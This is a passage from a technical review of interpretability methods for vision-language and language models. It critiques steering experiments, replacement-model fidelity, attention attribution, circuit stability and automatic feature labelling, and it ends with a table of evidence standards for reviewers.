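|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 70.6 | +0.22 | 10.4% | −2.33 | 14.4% |
| NLVR2 | 89.5 | +2.54 | 4.8% | −6.29 | 6.7% |
| VSR | 82.8 | +1.37 | 11.5% | −4.53 | 14.2% |
| SNLI-VE | 40.7 | −0.33 | 5.4% | −3.18 | 11.3% |
| CLEVR | 53.2 | +1.53 | 21.5% | −2.68 | 22.4% |

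The pattern set raised accuracy modestly on four of the five collections, but using both sets together lowered it on all five. The combined edit also lowered accuracy in three other vision-language models, while the pattern set helped in two of them. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other. Their average directions have a cosine of −0.33, so they partly cancel, and Zhou argues that normalisation then amplifies the remaining noise.

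Some of these effects are clearly real. NLVR2 has two possible answers, so every changed answer is either a correction or a new error. The figures imply that the pattern edit corrected about 55 answers and introduced 17 errors, while the combined edit corrected about 3 and introduced 98.

The explanation is much less certain. In Zhou's formula, a factor of 2 strengthens features and a factor of 0.5 weakens them. The edits had the same size but opposite directions. If the pattern features help, weakening them should lower accuracy even if the sets don't interfere with each other. A fair test would strengthen both sets together and also each set alone, but Zhou gives no results for the global set alone. The cancellation is also far from complete, since the sum of two equally long vectors with a cosine of −0.33 is about 1.16 times as long as either vector.

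The formula may not describe what the code did. A factor of 1 should change nothing, yet at layer 10 it lowered accuracy by 16.0 points and changed a third of the answers. The code may have replaced the activations with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which lowers accuracy by itself. If it did the same at layer 21, reconstruction could explain some of the changed answers there, and we would need to check the objection about opposite directions against the code.

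Zhou's control with permuted feature sets gives mixed evidence that the choice of features matters. On samples of 600 questions, the real pattern set raised accuracy by 1.03 points and the permuted one lowered it by 0.77, which supports this. For the combined edit, however, the real and permuted sets both changed 14.7 per cent of the answers. Accuracy fell by 1.67 points with the real sets and by 0.67 with the permuted ones, a difference of about six questions. So the large number of changed answers, which Zhou treats as a sign of interference, is not specific to these features.

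Setting the features in the pattern set to zero changed 57 per cent of the answers, and removing both sets changed 77 per cent. Zhou stresses that the pattern set makes up as little as 0.03 per cent of the dictionary, or about ten features. But only 32 features are active at any token, so these ten could be almost a third of the active ones. Removing ten other active features would show how much of the effect is specific to the pattern set.

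The label "pattern" is also doubtful. The picture comes before the question in Zhou's prompt, so the features at the image tokens cannot depend on the question. Pattern questions come with a special 3 × 3 panel of coloured tiles, and the one feature Zhou illustrates responds to those tiles. The set of features may detect the panel rather than help the model reason about patterns.

### Controls for an intervention

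Most of these doubts call for a comparison with another edit. For an exchange like the one between Mars and Earth, the main controls are:

- **Random features.** Researchers change the same number of other features in the same layers. For removal, these must be active on the same input, since removing an inactive feature does nothing.
- **Matched strength.** The control edit should change the residual stream by the same amount. Two edits of equal size can still affect the output very differently, so Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, compare edits that shift the output probabilities equally. This helps to separate the effect of steering from that of imperfect reconstruction.
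- **Unrelated prompts.** If activating the Earth features also makes the model answer "Earth" when asked to name a dog's breed, the edit is forcing a word into the output.
- **The original model.** Researchers repeat the same edit without the transcoders and compare the results.

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) ran further checks with transplants, replacing the keys and values at the image positions with those from another picture. The first check used a second copy of the same picture, and all 59 outputs stayed identical, which rules out a fault in the replacement procedure. Another check used a picture with a recoloured object that did not affect the count, so a model that transfers only the count should keep its answer.

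In its main experiment, *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) copies the vector at the last prompt token between the two pictures in each of 197 pairs with different counts, at each of the 36 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. For 12 pairs, it also takes the vector from an unrelated picture with the same prompt, topic and counts. If the vector carries the count, the one from the unrelated picture should work about as well as the one from the paired picture.

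### Why successful steering is not enough

Even a well-controlled edit can change the answer by using a feature that the model hardly relies on. Suppose an Earth feature has an activation of 0.5 on a photograph of Earth and adds 0.1 to the logit difference. If a researcher sets it to 20, it adds about 4, which may be enough to change the answer. The edit shows what the feature can do at 40 times its normal strength. Setting the feature to 0.5, its value on the Earth photograph, avoids this particular problem.

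Strong edits can also work by putting the model in a state it never reaches by itself. *MoRFI* (2026) tried to reverse a shift in activations between two versions of a language model. The best settings improved accuracy even though they pushed features well past their levels in either version. The paper suggests that later layers may correct for imprecise edits and produce similar outputs from different disturbed states.

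*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler failure, in which an edit joins two directions that the model does not connect. In its hypothetical example, a language model has an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. Another direction determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

Let the first number in a pair be the neuron's value (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and the second the verb direction (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). "The man next to the counter" gives (−2, −1), and the same sentence with "woman" gives (2, −1). Now take the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and copy only the component along it from the second sentence to the first:

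$$(-2, -1) + \big[(4, 0) \cdot u\big]\,u = (-2, -1) + (2, 2) = (0, 1)$$

The verb direction is now positive, so the model writes "are". When its features are unchanged, the model writes "is" after both sentences, but the test seems to show that it uses the subject's gender to choose a plural verb. Sutter and colleagues trained a linear map to find directions that pass the test, and found such features in real text models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the test is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

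Transcoders carry less of this risk because they are trained to reproduce the MLP block's output, not to find edits that succeed. But setting a feature by hand bypasses its encoder, so the test covers only what the feature does once it is active, not what activates it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering direction as a "control handle". According to the paper, arguing that the model itself uses the direction requires further evidence, such as effects that carry over to other kinds of input and combine properly with the model's other computations.

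For the planets, a more direct test would be to run the original model on the photograph of Earth while holding the Earth features at their values from the Mars run. If the picture normally leads to "Earth" through those features, the score for "Earth" should fall by about as much as the graph predicts. If the score barely changes, the model can reach the answer by another route, even if activating the same features in the Mars run always produces "Earth".

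## Telling a real mechanism from an artefact of the method

A circuit can pass an intervention test and still be partly an artefact of the method. The replacement model may compute the answer differently from the original, a new set of pictures may give a different circuit, and analysts may name features to fit the explanation they expect. Researchers can check for each of these, often with data they already have.

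### When the replacement model works differently

The corrected replacement model matches the original on the traced input by construction, so a better test is how often the uncorrected one gives the same answers as the original on new inputs. In a vision-language model, it helps to run this test with transcoders at all tokens, at image tokens only and at text tokens only. The test should also include a black picture in place of the real image, because high agreement is weak evidence if the model can guess the answers from the prompt.

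Reconstruction error can differ greatly between image and text tokens. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained transcoders for models that generate images. In FLUX.1[dev], the normalised error was 0.04 to 0.23 for image tokens and 0.001 to 0.029 for text tokens. In SD3.5-medium, the image error was only 0.013 to 0.062, but the transcoders used 867 to 2,986 active features per image token, compared with 137 to 584 in FLUX.

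These figures do not carry over to Gemma 3, but they suggest that a low average error can hide a high error on image tokens. Suppose a transcoder has an error of 0.20 on image tokens and 0.03 on text tokens, and image tokens make up 16 per cent of the test data, their approximate share in the training data of Yang and colleagues. If both kinds of token have the same mean and variance, the overall error is 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.03 = 0.057, which looks good.

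The share of influence that passes through error nodes also needs to be split between image and text positions. Suppose 30 per cent of the influence on an answer can be traced to the picture through features alone, and 25 per cent to the prompt. Another 35 per cent ends in error nodes at image positions, and 10 per cent in error nodes at text positions. The replacement score is 0.55, but the graph explains only 30 of the 65 percentage points on the image side, or 46 per cent. The true share may be lower, since an error node at a text position can contain information that came from the picture.

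Comparisons of these scores should use the same number of active features per token. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), JumpReLU transcoders had the worst reconstruction error of the designs tested but the second-best replacement score. The paper attributes this to their 452 active features per token, which gave influence more paths to follow. The paper also compares its own design, which can divide the active features unevenly among the layers, with a TopK rule applied to each layer separately. With 360 active features per token in both, its design scored 0.04 higher for replacement and 0.008 higher for completeness.

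Neither score measures how the model would respond to a change. *Circuit Tracing* likens the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. Researchers can measure the divergence by making the same edit in the replacement and original models and comparing the effects on later features and the answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, the effects of such edits were generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Yang and colleagues do not report how often their replacement model agrees with the original.

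Another option is to trace a task whose circuit is already known from other methods. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* does this with cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, on a task where the model must produce a number larger than the one in the prompt. The closest equivalent for images may be the position-based mechanism that Assouel and colleagues found in Qwen2-VL-7B, though it is less well established.

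### Why attention goes to a particular patch

A strong edge that explains very little is the typical sign that frozen attention weights have hidden something important. In one text example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to choose option B in a multiple-choice question. The graph showed a direct edge from the letter "B" to the answer "B", but it didn't show the important part, which is how the model selected B over the other letters.

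Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended Anthropic's attribution graphs to cover this step. Before a head turns its match scores into weights, each score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If sparse autoencoders (SAEs) express both streams as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair:

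$$s = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with constants and errors}$$

Here $x_q$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information, and $x_k$ is the residual stream at the position it attends to. $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations of features at these positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a "name this planet" feature is active at 2 on the last word, a "round disc" feature is active at 3 on a patch, and the product of their directions through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5. This pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

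A high score does not guarantee much attention, because attention is divided among all positions. If one patch scores 3 and the other 255 image tokens score 0, that patch gets only 7 per cent of the attention given to the picture. If 60 patches of the planet's disc all score 3, together they get 86 per cent, but each gets just 1.4 per cent. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't automatically identify which features keep attention away from other positions. This could be a bigger obstacle with hundreds of image tokens than with a short text.

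Calculating how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph is difficult when features are several layers apart, because information can take so many routes. At each layer of Gemma-3-4B, it can pass through one of eight heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes about 3.5 billion possible routes over ten layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and tracing only between neighbouring layers. However, contributions through MLP blocks are then nonlinear, whereas they are linear with transcoders, so the resulting graph may apply only to the exact prompt used.

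Kamath and colleagues' most useful example for vision-language models is a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Whether the question said "yellow" or "red", fairly similar features at "banana" fed the path to the answer, but different attention heads carried them. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another when it didn't. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one in the input to these heads' queries shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to recall the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

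A vision-language model could use similar attention heads to compare the word "red" with a strawberry in a picture. A graph with frozen attention might then show the strawberry's features contributing to both "Yes" and "No" without showing the comparison.

No published study appears to have applied this method to the image tokens of a vision-language model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with attention features and their query-key contributions, but for the text model Qwen3-1.7B. Its attention features come from Lorsa, a sparse substitute for attention layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that Lorsa does not simply copy the original heads' query-key computation. An explanation of why a Lorsa unit attends to a token may therefore not hold for the original heads.

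*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) cites studies that examine queries and keys in vision models, including work that separates position from content and work on how the models link patches of the same object. Its own method needs no trained dictionary, which could make it easier to apply to a vision-language model. The best causal evidence in such a model is still the key swap by Assouel and colleagues, which made Qwen2-VL read colours from the wrong object.

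Researchers can test whether attention matters for a particular question by running the model on a counterfactual picture while forcing it to use the attention weights from the original. Suppose the question is which animal is on the left, and the counterfactual is a mirror image. If the forced attention weights make the model give a wrong answer that it doesn't otherwise give, where the model attends is part of the mechanism, and the graph is missing it.

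### Circuits that change with the examples

A circuit may also reflect the sample of prompts more than the task. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits produced by the integrated-gradients method. It also cites Miller and colleagues (2024), who found that common measures of faithfulness depend on the evaluation setup.

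Anani and colleagues propose a way to keep only the stable parts:

1. Make many smaller samples of the examples by deleting each example with probability $p_{\text{del}}$.
2. Find a circuit for each sample with any existing method.
3. Include a part if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the circuits, exclude it if it is missing from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided.

The decisions then hold for any set of examples that differs from the original by at most $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions:

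$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.95$, $r$ is 5. Five replaced pictures would all be missing anyway in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of the samples. Replacing them can therefore lower a part's share of the votes by at most 41 points, from 95 to 54 per cent, which is still a majority. Anani and colleagues say that the certified decision stays the same, but under their rule a part with 54 per cent of the votes would be undecided, so the formula seems to guarantee only the majority.

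The guarantee also reduces the data available for finding each circuit. With 128 photographs and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, each circuit comes from about 13, which may be too few to find a good one.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and on GPT-2 small. On unusual pictures, the certified circuits were up to 56 per cent more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41 per cent fewer neurons. For crocodiles, the method kept neurons for teeth and left out neurons for birds, which presumably appeared in only some of the photographs. But if a misleading cue is present in every picture, such as water around every crocodile, its neurons will also be stable and the method can't remove them.

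Researchers who use attribution scores can run a similar check with little extra compute. The method of Nikankin and colleagues already calculates a score for every component on each pair of prompts. If researchers store these scores, they can average them over thousands of random subsets of the prompt pairs without running the model again, and see how often each component stays in the circuit.

A stable circuit can still combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed prompts from two unrelated tasks, such as adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. They then searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 5 per cent of connections.

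| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture looks at least as good as the separate ones, although neither separate circuit explains the other task. Of the mixture circuit's connections, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither. A circuit can therefore be highly faithful and still contain two mechanisms.

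Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They made variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs of variants, only one transferred in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, the circuit for the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on the first object but 0.27 on the eighth.

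The task with boxes accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. All 9 pairs in a task about repeated sequences transferred in both directions. One-way transfer is hard to interpret because one mechanism may contain the other. The strongest evidence of separate mechanisms comes from only 7 pairs, which showed no transfer.

They propose clustering the examples by their attribution scores and finding a circuit for each cluster, treating the clusters only as hypotheses to test. For pictures, a natural first test would be to find separate counting circuits for small and large numbers, then try each on the other range. Hasani and colleagues could decode larger counts only in later layers, so the two circuits may well differ.

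Like the choice of sample, the choice of ablation and measure can change which layers or routes seem important. The earlier comparisons showed this for ablating with noise or with real counterfactual pictures, and for measuring probabilities or logit differences. A conclusion is more convincing if it holds under at least two reasonable ablations and two reasonable measures.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

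Even with a fixed set of examples, more than one circuit can explain the same behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025. Suppose a model has five near-identical Mars features, and any one of them is enough to produce "Mars". Every non-empty subset of the five is then a faithful circuit, so there are 31 faithful circuits. A search that prefers small circuits will return only one of the features, and which one it returns may depend on tiny differences in their scores.

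The stability check of Anani and colleagues works badly when two features are equivalent. If the search chooses one in half of the samples and the other in the rest, each gets 50 per cent of the votes. Both stay undecided, so the certified circuit contains neither, although the model needs at least one of them. This could be common with images, where neighbouring patches and duplicate features often carry the same information.

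Researchers can look for alternative routes by switching off the whole circuit and searching again. If the model still answers correctly, the second search should find another route, but the model may use that route only when the first is missing. Kamath and colleagues suspected such compensation in Haiku. They had to edit between 3 and 10 per cent of the heads to change an answer, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads.

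How much this matters depends on the claim. Any one of the 31 circuits is enough to support the claim that one Mars feature suffices for the answer, but not that the model names the planet through that particular feature.

### Features from random networks

A clear feature doesn't prove that training produced a mechanism for it. Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can yield features that look meaningful. This is probably because the input already has structure. If you multiply a set of vectors by a large random matrix, the distances between them stay roughly the same. Patches of similar colour would therefore still lie close together, and a sparse dictionary could learn a "rust-coloured" feature from them.

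In a vision-language model, a random decoder would start with even more structure, because its image tokens come from a trained encoder. If the encoder already separates Mars from Earth, a dictionary for the first layers of a random decoder could contain a Mars feature, which would be evidence only about the encoder. It is therefore useful to compare the trained model with two controls, one with a random decoder and one with both the decoder and the encoder random. Features that are just as clear with a random decoder are poor evidence that the decoder has learned to compute anything. Yang and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

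A "rust-coloured" feature can still accurately describe its input in both networks, but the networks should differ when researchers test the feature's effect. A random decoder does not name planets, so removing the feature could not selectively lower the decoder's score for "Mars". The random baseline is therefore most important for claims based only on what activates a feature, including many labels for image features.

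### Grouping and naming by machine

An analyst who knows that the picture shows Mars may be more likely to see planets in a feature's examples, and may leave out features that don't fit. Automatic labelling could reduce this problem and save time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph by hand can take one to two hours.

Patel and colleagues automated the description and grouping of features for the text model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five text examples and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the others in batches, and merged or removed groups. This cost about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with about 585.

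They used two tests to compare the groups with ones made by people for 15 graphs. In the first, a language model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the second, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated a feature in the group.

| Groups | Correct feature (%) | Correct texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6 | 81.8 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8 | 81.7 |
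| Automatic, all features | 93.4 | 83.2 |
| Random | 22.1 | 54.7 |
| Guessing | 10 | 50 |

The first test favours the automatic groups, which seem much better than the human ones on it. The software groups features by their descriptions, so features in a group have similar descriptions, whereas people may also group features that have the same effect on later nodes. When the software groups all features except those it leaves out as irrelevant, the wrong options also become easier to rule out, because they come from the features left out. On the second test, which uses the texts themselves, automatic and human groups score almost the same.

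Patel and colleagues also used 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The software found a group of features for the intermediate place (Texas in this example) in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained the features but the software missed them. The third graph contained none. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activation raised it.

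However, the software had access to the prompt and the model's three most likely answers. GPT-5 mini can connect Dallas to Texas, so it may have looked for a Texas group because, like a person, it expected to find one. The interventions show that the groups matter, but not that the software would have found them without this hint. Hiding the prompt, or adding features from an unrelated graph, would test this.

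The method also does not use each feature's layer and position or the edges between features. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. Other methods use more of this information. Patel and colleagues describe *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) as grouping features by how they respond to related prompts, and another recent method clusters neurons by their attributions. If different methods produce the same groups, the groups depend less on one analyst's choices or one program's design.

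For images, grouping the features of a 2,000-feature graph would cost about 2 dollars at the same rate, but collecting the pictures that activate those features would take about 40 H100 hours at the rate Yang and colleagues report. The language model would also have to judge what the pictures have in common, which is harder than doing so for texts. At a minimum, two people or programs should label the features independently, without seeing the traced picture or the answer, and then test the labels on new pictures.

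### A table for reviewers

The table lists common claims from tracing studies. Steering tests also need the controls described earlier, such as equally strong edits to random active features.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The graph describes the original model. | Answer agreement on new pictures, error shares for image and text, and the same edit in both models | The edit changes the answer only in the replacement model. |
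| The model normally uses this path. | Holding the path's features at counterfactual values in the original model lowers the logit difference about as much as predicted. | The logit difference barely changes, even with compensating routes frozen. |
| A head attends to a patch because of a certain feature. | Changing the feature in the head's queries or keys moves its attention. | Attention stays on the patch. |
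| One circuit performs the whole task. | Its parts recur across random subsets, and circuits from different variants of the task work on each other. | Circuits from two variants fail on each other. |
| The model has no other route to the answer. | With the circuit switched off, performance falls to chance and a second search finds nothing. | The model still answers correctly. |
| The decoder has learned to compute this feature. | A decoder with random weights does not give an equally clear feature. | The random decoder gives one. |
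| The label describes the feature. | Independent labels agree and predict activations on new pictures, including lookalikes. | The feature responds equally to lookalikes. |

### Applying it to Mars and to counting

So far, the Mars graph supports only the narrower claim that the chosen features can control the answer in the replacement model. Meeting the minimum for the first claim requires repeating the exchange with Earth in the original model.

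The graph also comes from a single photograph. To test whether the mechanism generalizes, researchers could trace 20 different photographs of Mars and count how often the joint feature contributes most to the answer. If other features contribute more in most of the photographs, the published circuit doesn't show how the model usually produces the answer.

The joint feature is fairly easy to check. If its label is right, it should respond to grey photographs of Mars and to texts about the planet, but not to a rust-coloured ball or the Mars chocolate bar. A random decoder is unlikely to produce it, because nothing in random weights would link the planet's appearance to its name. The "planet" and "space shuttle" features are more doubtful, since a dark background could explain both. The lack of explanations for attention matters less here than in most graphs, because there is only one object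 to attend to.

Che and colleagues patched the original Qwen model, so their importance scores for the counting heads come from that model and not from a replacement model. The top three heads score well above the threshold of 0.05 and would probably stay above it with different pictures. The total of 43 heads is much less certain because many of them score close to the threshold. Resampling the pairs of pictures would show how many stay above it.

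We also don't know whether the same heads do the counting in every picture. A fair test would rank the heads separately for one to four dots, for five to ten dots and for photographs, then check whether the top heads from each group also work on the other pictures. Che and colleagues would also need to switch off the top heads together and search again, because heads in later layers might take over, as they may have done in Haiku.

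The heads' roles are harder to establish than their importance. If the label "difficulty detector" is right, for example, the head should also respond to hard questions that involve no counting. People who don't know the proposed roles should also choose the same label from its decoded words. The routing heads' attention also needs explaining. Head 10 in layer 18 attends mostly to the background, and its attention pattern alone cannot show whether it is reading a total there or something else.
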